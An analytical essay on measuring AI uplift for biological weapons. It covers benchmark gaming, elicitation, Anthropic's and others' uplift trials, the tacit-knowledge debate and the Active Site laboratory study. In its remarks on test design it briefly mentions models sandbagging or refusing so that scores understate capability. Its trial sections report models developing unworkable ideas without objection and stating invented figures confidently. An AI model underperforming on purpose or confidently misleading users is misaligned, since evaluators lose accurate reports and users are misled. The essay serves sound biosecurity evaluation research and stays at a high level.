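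Forecasters with money on Question A can rarely influence the score. The exceptions are people who work for a developer or for SecureBio, who might see a result early or be able to leak questions. A tournament can bar them from taking part but would struggle to enforce the rule.

A forecasting question therefore adds little pressure by itself. If a $10,000 prize depends on Question A, and crossing the same threshold would cost a developer $10 million in safeguards and delays, the prize adds 0.1% to the money at stake. Most of the pressure comes from whatever else depends on the score, so a question that borrows its threshold from a company's safety policy is exposed to the same pressure as the policy. Developers would have a reason to influence the question itself if, say, a government made safeguards compulsory as soon as Question A resolved Yes.

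### What the remedies cost

Thaker and colleagues recommend that tests keep some questions private, which is the best protection against leaks. But expert questions are expensive, and even WMDP's quiz-like items cost about $50 each. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key, which matters when experts disagree as much as they do on the VCT. And private questions don't detect a filter that recognises the subject, as the 31.7% result on unseen questions shows.

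Using several tests makes gaming harder, as long as the tests differ in format, but the question then needs a rule for mixed results. Astra's results on OpenAI's four tests, adjusted for refusals, would satisfy "any of the four" but not "all four". A single leak can produce a Yes under the "any" rule, and a developer can prevent a Yes under the "all" rule by lowering one score. "Three of the four" is safer against both problems, but it still leaves the forecaster at risk if OpenAI retires one or two of the tests.

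A named elicitation method, meaning a fixed procedure for drawing out what a model can do, deals with refusals and some sandbagging. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. They also want developers to say which results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered these in advance. A question can require the same details and a second answer format. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, rescored 1,076 WMDP questions without showing the model the options side by side, which removes many of the clues. However, a procedure designed for 2026 models may miss much of what a 2028 model can do. It may also require a version of the model without refusals and filters, which only the developer can provide. Ho and Berg suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust than developers,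 but note that these testers often lack access before release.

The most direct check is to compare test scores with the results of laboratory trials. If novices using a model that scores 60% do no better in the laboratory than novices using one that scores 45%, forecasters should stop treating the extra 15 points as added danger. Ho and Berg suggest running such trials regularly, perhaps every six months. Even that schedule would produce only ten comparisons in five years, each of them expensive. Ten would be enough to show that a test had become useless, but probably not to set a precise threshold.

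### Whether end-to-end criteria escape the problem

Completing a harmless laboratory sequence is still a proxy, so Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional argument applies to it, as it does to every inexact measure. But a false Yes is much harder to produce than on a knowledge test, because participants can't complete an experiment with leaked answers alone. A developer could train its model on the exact protocol in the trial, which would help participants without making the model much more useful for anything else. However, the developer would have to learn the tasks in advance, and novices would still have to carry them out by hand.

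A false No is still easy to produce. A model that refuses or sandbags gives less help in a laboratory, as it does on a written test, and a developer can decline to provide its strongest model. A sponsor can also pay for a trial that is too small. With 25 people in each group, a rise from 5 finishers to 10 would give a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, while the same rates with 100 in each group would exclude it. Question B's minimum of 200 participants guards against small trials, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from running no trial, which is the easiest way to get a false No.

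## Trials in which people plan or answer on paper

A trial is much cheaper if nobody has to enter a laboratory. Researchers give some participants AI and the rest only the internet, then ask everyone to answer questions or write a plan. Questions can have an answer key, but plans need expert graders, who usually follow a rubric listing what earns marks. The comparison measures uplift in what people can write down, but it doesn't test whether a plan works or whether its author could carry it out.

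### Two studies from 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, planned a biological attack as an exercise. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the plans made with AI had flaws that left them very unlikely to succeed. Participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the AI-assisted plans might have scored higher without refusals.

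OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. These gains were not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If each group had 25 experts and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain would run from about −0.3 to 2.0, which includes both no help and substantial help. Detecting a gain of 0.88 reliably would take about 80 experts per group.

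Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023. Neither is good evidence about current AI.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. In that trial, two groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic reported that even the best plan in a similar exercise contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

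For later models Anthropic set a narrower task. Biologists with doctorates, but without any background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each marking an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic gives these results in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview:

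| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. No group came close, and no participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The groups are not fully comparable. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other two had three days, which may help explain why the newer Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse than Opus 4.5.

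Even the 1.8 threshold is well short of reliable success. If failures at each gate were independent, about 15% of protocols would have no failures when the average was 1.8, compared with 0.7% when it was 4.3. Errors probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so flawless ones would be more common than this, but the calculation shows that the average can improve a lot before many plans would work.

Anthropic also compared the Mythos Preview group with six people who had only the internet, and found that the group with AI wrote significantly better protocols. On one reading of Anthropic's chart, the AI group averaged 0.64 of the available marks and the internet group 0.37, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the internet group's score at 0.27. The uplift is therefore about 1.7 or 2.4 times, so a question with a threshold of two could resolve either way. The figure of 33 biologists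 sometimes given for this trial includes five runs with no human, so there were only 28 people: the six controls and the 10 and 12 people using the two newest models.

### Why the best plans would still fail

A separate trial asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The outside graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and specialists found technical gaps in even the highest-rated ones. The graders also noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it in detail without objecting. In a different exercise, however, experts using the same model produced largely feasible scenarios. How much the model helps therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the user can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

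Anthropic reported similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, wrote attack plans, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high uplift on most steps, but this was only their impression, since no team worked without the model for comparison. Reviewers found that the model chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and underestimated how often laboratory steps fail. It also stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

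Another Mythos 5 trial did have a control group, but a tiny one. Seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic says that the model provided "significant uplift" over the controls. If each chemist with the model is compared with each chemist without it, a standard rank test could reach the usual 5% level only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of the 21 pairs. Without the individual scores, it isn't clear whether "significant" means statistically significant.

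Small groups also make it hard to compare one model with the next. In a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from an engineered disease, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to three teams with general biologists and three with specialists. Two of the general teams beat all the specialists, and Anthropic treated this as its strongest evidence that the model could replace scarce expertise. But if specialist knowledge made no difference, general teams would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists were slightly ahead. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, which is perhaps better evidence than the ranking.

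Mythos 5.1 had many of the earlier faults. It gave optimistic plans and revised them only when someone challenged it, and reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to question the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This is a problem for unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from expert help but are the least able to check it.

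### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, used existing tests instead of attack plans. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience to do two sets of longer tasks with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check them against each other.

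AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%, or about 3.5 times the baseline. The difference between the two measures is larger when the baseline is higher. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would give an accuracy of 81%, only 1.6 times the baseline. A question that required novices to become "four times as accurate" would resolve Yes if judged by the paper's wording, but No if judged by its percentages.

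The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% if the baseline is 5%. Even 12% is more than double the baseline, so this is much stronger evidence of uplift than either study from 2024.

Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, against 5.1% for novices without AI, and 41.3% against 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with pathogens. The widest gap was on a coding task, 77.8% against 16.7%. Both groups scored zero on another coding task in the same set.

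Four of the tests had expert baselines, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. They beat the expert average on the VCT and scored 41.3% to the experts' 31.0% on the pathogen test, but they lost on a molecular biology test, 25.3% to 32.5%. The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. The result supports the claim that novices with AI and more time can outscore experts without AI, but it doesn't show how experts would score with AI.

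Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on molecular biology, almost twice the assisted novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where the novices scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored about the same as the average model. They clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very difficult questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. That result is less convincing because some participants had found the questions published in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early.

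Participants with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without AI. An attacker who can't tell which answers are correct would still have trouble using them, particularly in a procedure where one error causes failure.

AI gave no measurable help on long-form virology, the task most like writing a full plan. Participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so participants only had to interpret it and AI's ability to find information was of little use. The instructions also accidentally left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in one part. This affected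 both groups, so it mainly weakens the comparison between people and models. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help with planning, but it suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source.

### Five times 25%

A criterion that uses a ratio can be impossible to meet when the baseline is high. The Claude Opus 4 threshold that Ho and Berg questioned was five times a baseline of 25%. If the rubric has a maximum of 100%, a perfect plan scores only four times the baseline, so no model could cross the threshold.

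The maximum possible ratio is one divided by the baseline. It is 20 when people without AI score 5%, four when they score 25% and two when they score 50%. A ratio threshold therefore becomes harder to reach, and eventually impossible, as the control group's score rises.

"Five times" could be reinterpreted in at least two ways, and a resolver would have no grounds for choosing between them. If the baseline score were 25%, the AI group would need 62.5% for five times the odds, or 85% for one-fifth as many lost marks. A simple fix is to state the required score for both groups, such as "at least 75% with AI and no more than 30% without it".

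The baseline is also uncertain. With nine people in the control group and a standard deviation of 20 points between individuals, a measured average of 25% is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 10% to 40%. A threshold of five times the true average would then fall between about 50% and 200%, so it could be easy or impossible to reach depending on which nine people took part.

### When the rubric is secret

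Anthropic did not publish the rubric for that trial. Secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed list of what makes an attack plan good would help an attacker. But Anthropic also left out the range of possible scores, which Ho and Berg point out could be published without revealing anything dangerous.

Consider a question that relies on such a rubric:

> *Invented question C.* Before 31 December 2027, will Anthropic report that people using one of its models scored at least three times as high as a group with only the internet on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon?

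If Anthropic reports 75% for the AI group and 25% for the control group, the resolver can calculate a ratio of three. But if Anthropic has since made the rubric stricter, or given more marks to steps where AI is useful, the same plans might have produced a different ratio under the old rubric, and nobody outside the company could check. If Anthropic reports only that uplift was "moderate", the resolver can't calculate a ratio, and the only defensible answer to the question is "ambiguous".

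Counting critical failures is better because the scale has a fixed top and bottom and zero has a clear meaning. One possible question is whether biologists with AI will average fewer than 1.8 failures on the same 18 gates. The resolver would still have to trust Anthropic that the gates had not changed, but an independent expert could read the rubric and confirm this, so the rubric would not have to be published.

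A forecast about a trial's result also can't be checked unless the trial is run again. Anthropic ran the protocol trial for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but did not report one for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. The biology results in its card for Claude Opus 5 come only from automated tests. The company now says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A forecaster who asked after Mythos Preview whether the next model would get below 1.8 failures would still have no answer.

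### Is a graded plan a better criterion than a test score?

A graded plan is better evidence of uplift than a knowledge test score, because the trial includes the user and can include a comparison group. A long plan also reveals errors that short questions miss. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than twice the expert average, yet every protocol written with it had at least two fatal errors. Someone who saw only the VCT score would probably have overestimated the danger.

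A failed plan, like a failed test, is more informative than a passing one. If graders correctly identify an error that would ruin the procedure, the plan won't work as written, although someone in a laboratory might notice the problem and fix it. If they find no error, the plan may still fail for reasons that can't be seen on paper. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test the biological designs its models produced in these evaluations, so its graders can only predict whether the designs would work.

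A graded plan is usually a worse way to settle a forecasting question, because experts disagree and there are rarely enough of them for the disagreement to average out. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so a question with a threshold of 2.5 would resolve differently depending on which average it used. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But it objects that the decision relies too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that no third party checked it.

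Zhang and colleagues' design is a good compromise for most questions. It compares people with people, and most of its tasks have an answer key, so their scores don't depend on a grader's opinion. A question based on it should specify the required accuracy for both groups and require new, unpublished items. It should also require far more than ten participants for the short tests, because hundreds of answers from the same ten novices are weak evidence of how other novices would use AI.

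A graded plan is worth the extra work when a forecasting question is about combining many steps correctly, which separate test items can't measure. The criteria should then require a rubric fixed in advance, a simultaneous control group and several independent graders who don't know which participants had AI. They should also require both an average score and a count of the plans with no fatal error. None of the trials described here meets all of these conditions, so forecasters should treat their results as useful evidence about uplift but avoid writing questions that depend on the next such trial.

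## The tacit-knowledge objection and the record of past weapons programmes

Some specialists in biological weapons expect novices to fail in the laboratory even with a sound plan and help from AI, because they think the work depends on tacit knowledge that novices lack. If they are right, test scores and graded plans are weak evidence of what an attacker could do. Their evidence comes mostly from weapons programmes that ended before chatbots existed.

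### From Polanyi to arms control

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1960s as "We know more than we can tell". According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he argued that scientists rely on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge moves between laboratories. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, retells the story behind one of his papers in Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed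 how it was done. The sapphire hung from a greased thread, and the Soviet team had used grease from human skin instead of animal fat. Even after seeing this, the British scientists needed about a year to get equally good results.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, brought the idea of tacit knowledge into arms control. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, and a later builder would have to reinvent them. Their evidence, described in a version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The Soviet case bears most directly on AI, because the team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Copying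 it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi note three limits to this evidence. Those years include the time spent producing the nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress the judgement that only testing can teach. Each later country's first test also seems to have worked, which counts against a very strong version of the theory.

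Designing a weapon on paper may need much less tacit knowledge than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, had to design one from unclassified sources. Their design, like a graded plan, showed what people could work out from public information, but not whether they could have built the weapon.

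### Skill, unwritten know-how and teams

People use "tacit knowledge" for at least three different things. One is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle or holding a pipette correctly. Ouagrham-Gormley also mentions scientists who can see that their cells look "happy" but can't explain how they know.

Unwritten know-how is different, because someone could write it down but nobody has. The skin grease is an example, since one sentence would have passed on the trick. The year of practice that followed suggests that the measurement also took bodily skill. Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar distinction in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. According to reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, she follows Collins in separating knowledge that people could put into words, once direct contact has brought it to light, from knowledge that is too unconscious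 or complex to express.

A team can also know things that no member knows alone. Ouagrham-Gormley found that scientists at some former Soviet weapons facilities held their expertise individually, while at others the whole team held it. After 1991, Western governments paid the scientists to stay where they were so that they would not work for other countries. She concluded that where the whole team held the expertise, the money helped preserve the ability to make weapons because it kept the team together.

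AI probably affects these three kinds of knowledge differently. A model could supply the tip about grease if any expert had ever mentioned it online. It can coach someone through a manual skill, but the person still has to practise. It could answer questions in place of an absent specialist, but it couldn't replace the habits of people who have worked together for years.

### Three claims in one objection

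The tacit-knowledge objection combines three claims:

- Making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.
- Text, including the answers of an AI model, cannot convey that knowledge.
- Written tests do not measure it.

Weapons work could require tacit knowledge even if the other two claims were false. For example, a procedure might depend on ten tricks that no paper mentions but that any experienced virologist would explain if asked. A model that had learned those explanations could reproduce them, and a test based on virologists' own problems could measure whether it had learned them.

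Even if text cannot convey a skill, an attacker may not need that skill. In a laboratory, for example, a ready-made kit might remove the difficult step. Written tests can also detect a skill that they cannot teach. Experienced cyclists would probably do better than other people on questions about how a bicycle behaves in a tight bend, even though reading the answers would teach nobody to ride. This is a reason to be wary of giving AI models tests designed for people, since a model can learn the answers without the experience that normally comes with them.

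A test can fail to measure practical skill, whether or not an attacker needs that skill. WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, although Li and colleagues say it covers some tacit knowledge, such as troubleshooting. People disagree about how much more of it the VCT measures. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts listed tacit knowledge among the things that make AI hard to evaluate rigorously in biology.

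These distinctions affect forecasts. Someone who thinks weapons work needs unwritten know-how that AI can supply should expect large uplift. Thinking only that the tests are poor gives no reason to expect either large or small uplift.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. One of her main examples is Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its first staff were excellent virologists from Novosibirsk, and its director was a famous smallpox expert. They still spent about five years learning weapons work, even with weapons scientists from another facility teaching them. American veterans told her they had started from nothing and needed about two decades. She adds that experience with one disease agent helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches agents largely has to start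 again.

The Soviet programme eventually produced weapons agents in very large quantities, despite rigid planning, shortages and secrecy that led some staff to fake results. Eden and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The case shows that capable people could acquire the knowledge given teachers, several years and a state's resources, but not what they could have done with only written instructions.

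Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme so far, but it failed. Ouagrham-Gormley's book attributes some of its problems to the loss of tacit knowledge when the group moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Secrecy also causes a more general problem. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly through long periods of working side by side, but a covert programme keeps its members apart and limits what they tell each other.

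Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, studied a civilian case, the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus that scientists in New York announced in 2002. One step was taught in schools, yet some members of the laboratory were much better at it than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there and learned to do it, but couldn't repeat it after returning home, perhaps because the water was different. This suggests that even teaching in person may not be enough. But if the water was the cause, someone could in principle measure the difference and write it down.

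Vogel, Revill and Jefferson do not treat tacit knowledge as a ready-made measure of danger. Vogel's article *Bioweapons proliferation* argues that existing accounts of tacit knowledge are inadequate for assessing threats. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, call the concept "somewhat slippery" and say that people define it in different ways and often neglect it.

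### How much a few failures can prove

Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers five programmes. She considers the American and Soviet programmes successful, within limits, and those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo unsuccessful. Three failures are very little evidence, because even if they had been identical and independent attempts, the true chance of success could have been as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

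The failures also have other explanations. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) emphasises management, the organisation of work and the social environment. These factors matter partly because they affect how well tacit knowledge spreads, but a badly run programme could fail even if every skill it needed were written in a manual.

For example, suppose someone is 50% confident that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, and thinks such a barrier would make 95% of programmes fail. Three independent failures would raise their confidence to 97% if bad organisation and secrecy would make only 30% of programmes fail without that barrier, but only to 58% if they would make 85% fail.

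The record therefore supports the claim that building a biological weapon is much harder than getting the materials and reading the papers. It is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is the reason, and almost no evidence that AI cannot supply that knowledge, because none of these programmes had an AI model to consult. State programmes may also have attempted more than a terrorist would need to. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the same problem about nuclear weapons, where every well-documented programme was meant to produce more than one crude bomb.

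### The reply that words are enough

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break technical work into "elements of success" that a model can describe in words. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb with information from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they consider his work easily more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

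They also asked three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that all three gave accurate guidance and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while people can't easily articulate it, so a trick stops being tacit once someone explains it. Text then cannot convey tacit knowledge, almost by definition, and the question becomes how much of the necessary knowledge nobody has explained. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition also covers knowledge that people could express but have not. Both sides could therefore agree on the facts about the skin grease but disagree about whether it is tacit knowledge.

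Breivik is a good counterexample to the idea that nobody can learn demanding practical work alone. But he is one person, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded. Sceptics can also reply that chemicals are more predictable than living organisms, which respond to conditions that laboratories often don't measure. Breivik's manifesto also advocated using anthrax, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or was able to produce it. This absence is weak evidence for the sceptics unless he seriously tried to do either.

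Breivik's notes describe repeated troubleshooting and decisions that written instructions did not settle. This suggests that instructions may only have to get someone far enough to learn the rest by practice. If so, the need for tacit knowledge would delay an attacker rather than stop one, and the important question would be whether AI shortens the delay.

The poliovirus conversations don't resolve that question, because both sides can accept that a model gives accurate instructions. They disagree about what happens when an inexperienced person tries to follow them.

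### Kits, video, outsourcing and automated laboratories

Other critics argue that technology is reducing the skill an attacker needs. Li and colleagues point to laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories. Revill and Jefferson think that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, and a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe, and a kit can replace a judgement with a measured ingredient. An automated laboratory carries out the movements itself and leaves the user to write instructions, which AI can help with.

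Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the assumption that anyone can use a new machine regardless of skill. She says that watching a task is different from doing it, and research on laboratories suggests that people need several months to a year to pick up a tacit skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi add the example of Iraq, which bought specialised equipment and software for its nuclear programme but lacked skilled staff and had no working weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also contributed to this failure by forcing Iraq to use a harder method of obtaining nuclear material.

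Automation is the more serious challenge to the objection, because it can remove the need for a bodily skill without anyone having to put that skill into words. Iraq's experience with 1980s equipment is poor evidence about modern laboratory robots, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that machines can do work that used to require tacit skill. But an attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory and have to notice when something had gone wrong. In her introduction to the reviews, Eden asks which skills the gene-editing tool CRISPR still requires and which it makes unnecessary. The same question applies to each kit or robot, and the answer will differ between tasks.

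### What each side should expect from a laboratory trial

A trial with novices could test much of this. It would be most informative if, besides the usual groups with and without AI, it included one group with an expert teaching at the bench and another with the same expert answering only in writing. The two sides' arguments imply different results:

| What the trial compares | If text cannot convey the necessary skill | If words are enough |
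|---|---|---|
| AI with the internet alone | About as many people finish the whole sequence | Clearly more people finish with AI |
| An expert at the bench with an expert who only writes | Many more finish with the expert at the bench | The two groups do about equally well |
| Reasons for failure in the AI group | People fail at manual steps despite having correct instructions | People fail mostly because the advice was wrong or they didn't ask |
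| A model with high test scores with a weaker one | The better model makes little difference | The better model helps more, if the test measures useful knowledge |

Suppose that, of 100 people in each group, 5 finish the task with the internet, 7 with AI, 10 with an expert who advises in writing, and 40 with an expert beside them at the bench. The limits of written advice would then seem to be the obstacle, and a better model might not help much. If 38 finished with the expert's written advice instead of 10, written advice would be enough and the weak point would be the quality of the AI's advice, so forecasters should expect uplift to grow as models improve. If hardly anyone finished in any group, the task might be too hard for the time allowed.

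If a tacit skill takes months to learn, sceptics should expect few people to finish in eight weeks, whatever help they have. A low completion rate would then not show whether AI could help someone who kept trying for a year. Recording how quickly people improve between attempts would help to distinguish a delay from a lasting barrier.

A positive result would also answer only part of the objection. Large uplift in a trial of novices working alone on harmless tasks would show that AI can help novices with ordinary laboratory techniques, which sceptics often doubt. But such tasks don't require a team's shared knowledge or the specialised expertise that Vector's virologists spent five years acquiring, so sceptics could still reasonably argue that a weapon requires more.

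## Trials in real laboratories

The two best-documented laboratory trials compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Both measured the laboratory work participants finished rather than what they wrote. Neither had a group taught at the bench by an expert. One was a pilot with ten people, and the other, with 153, is the largest public study of its kind.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

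Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. Each had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. The samples were checked for the protein by mass spectrometry. Five participants had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one without it.

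If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The effect of second attempts is unclear because the paper describes one more success in each group, which would make four with AI and two without, but gives the final count as four and three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping to write a prompt, so the results don't show what either group would have achieved without that help.

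The observations from these trials are more useful than the scores. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A written test wouldn't detect this delay, because a correct answer earns the same mark whatever its length.

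Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should not depend on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will usually be too small. They would rather record in detail how far each person gets and how AI helped. The second trial did record this, but it also set out to test for a significant difference.

### 153 novices over eight weeks

Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so "novice" means someone new to lab work who may well have studied biology. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The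 models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so that the two groups started with similar skills.

The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Micropipetting was a warm-up, and RNA quantification was an extra task at the end. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

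Scoring was blinded. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers mixed samples from both groups before passing them to scientists who didn't know which group each came from. Instruments then measured the samples against set thresholds. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth after the study ended, because they had given participants too little starting material. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour AI. But a forecasting question that used the original threshold could not have been resolved from the published results.

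### What the trial found

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, and on this measure AI made no detectable difference:

| Task | Completed with AI (of 77) | Completed with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
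| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest. If AI didn't help, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that would occur 2.5% of the time if AI didn't help. But the test counted only differences in AI's favour, and counting both directions would have given about 5%. Active Site also didn't correct for testing several tasks. Still, people with AI finished cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so AI probably did help a little.

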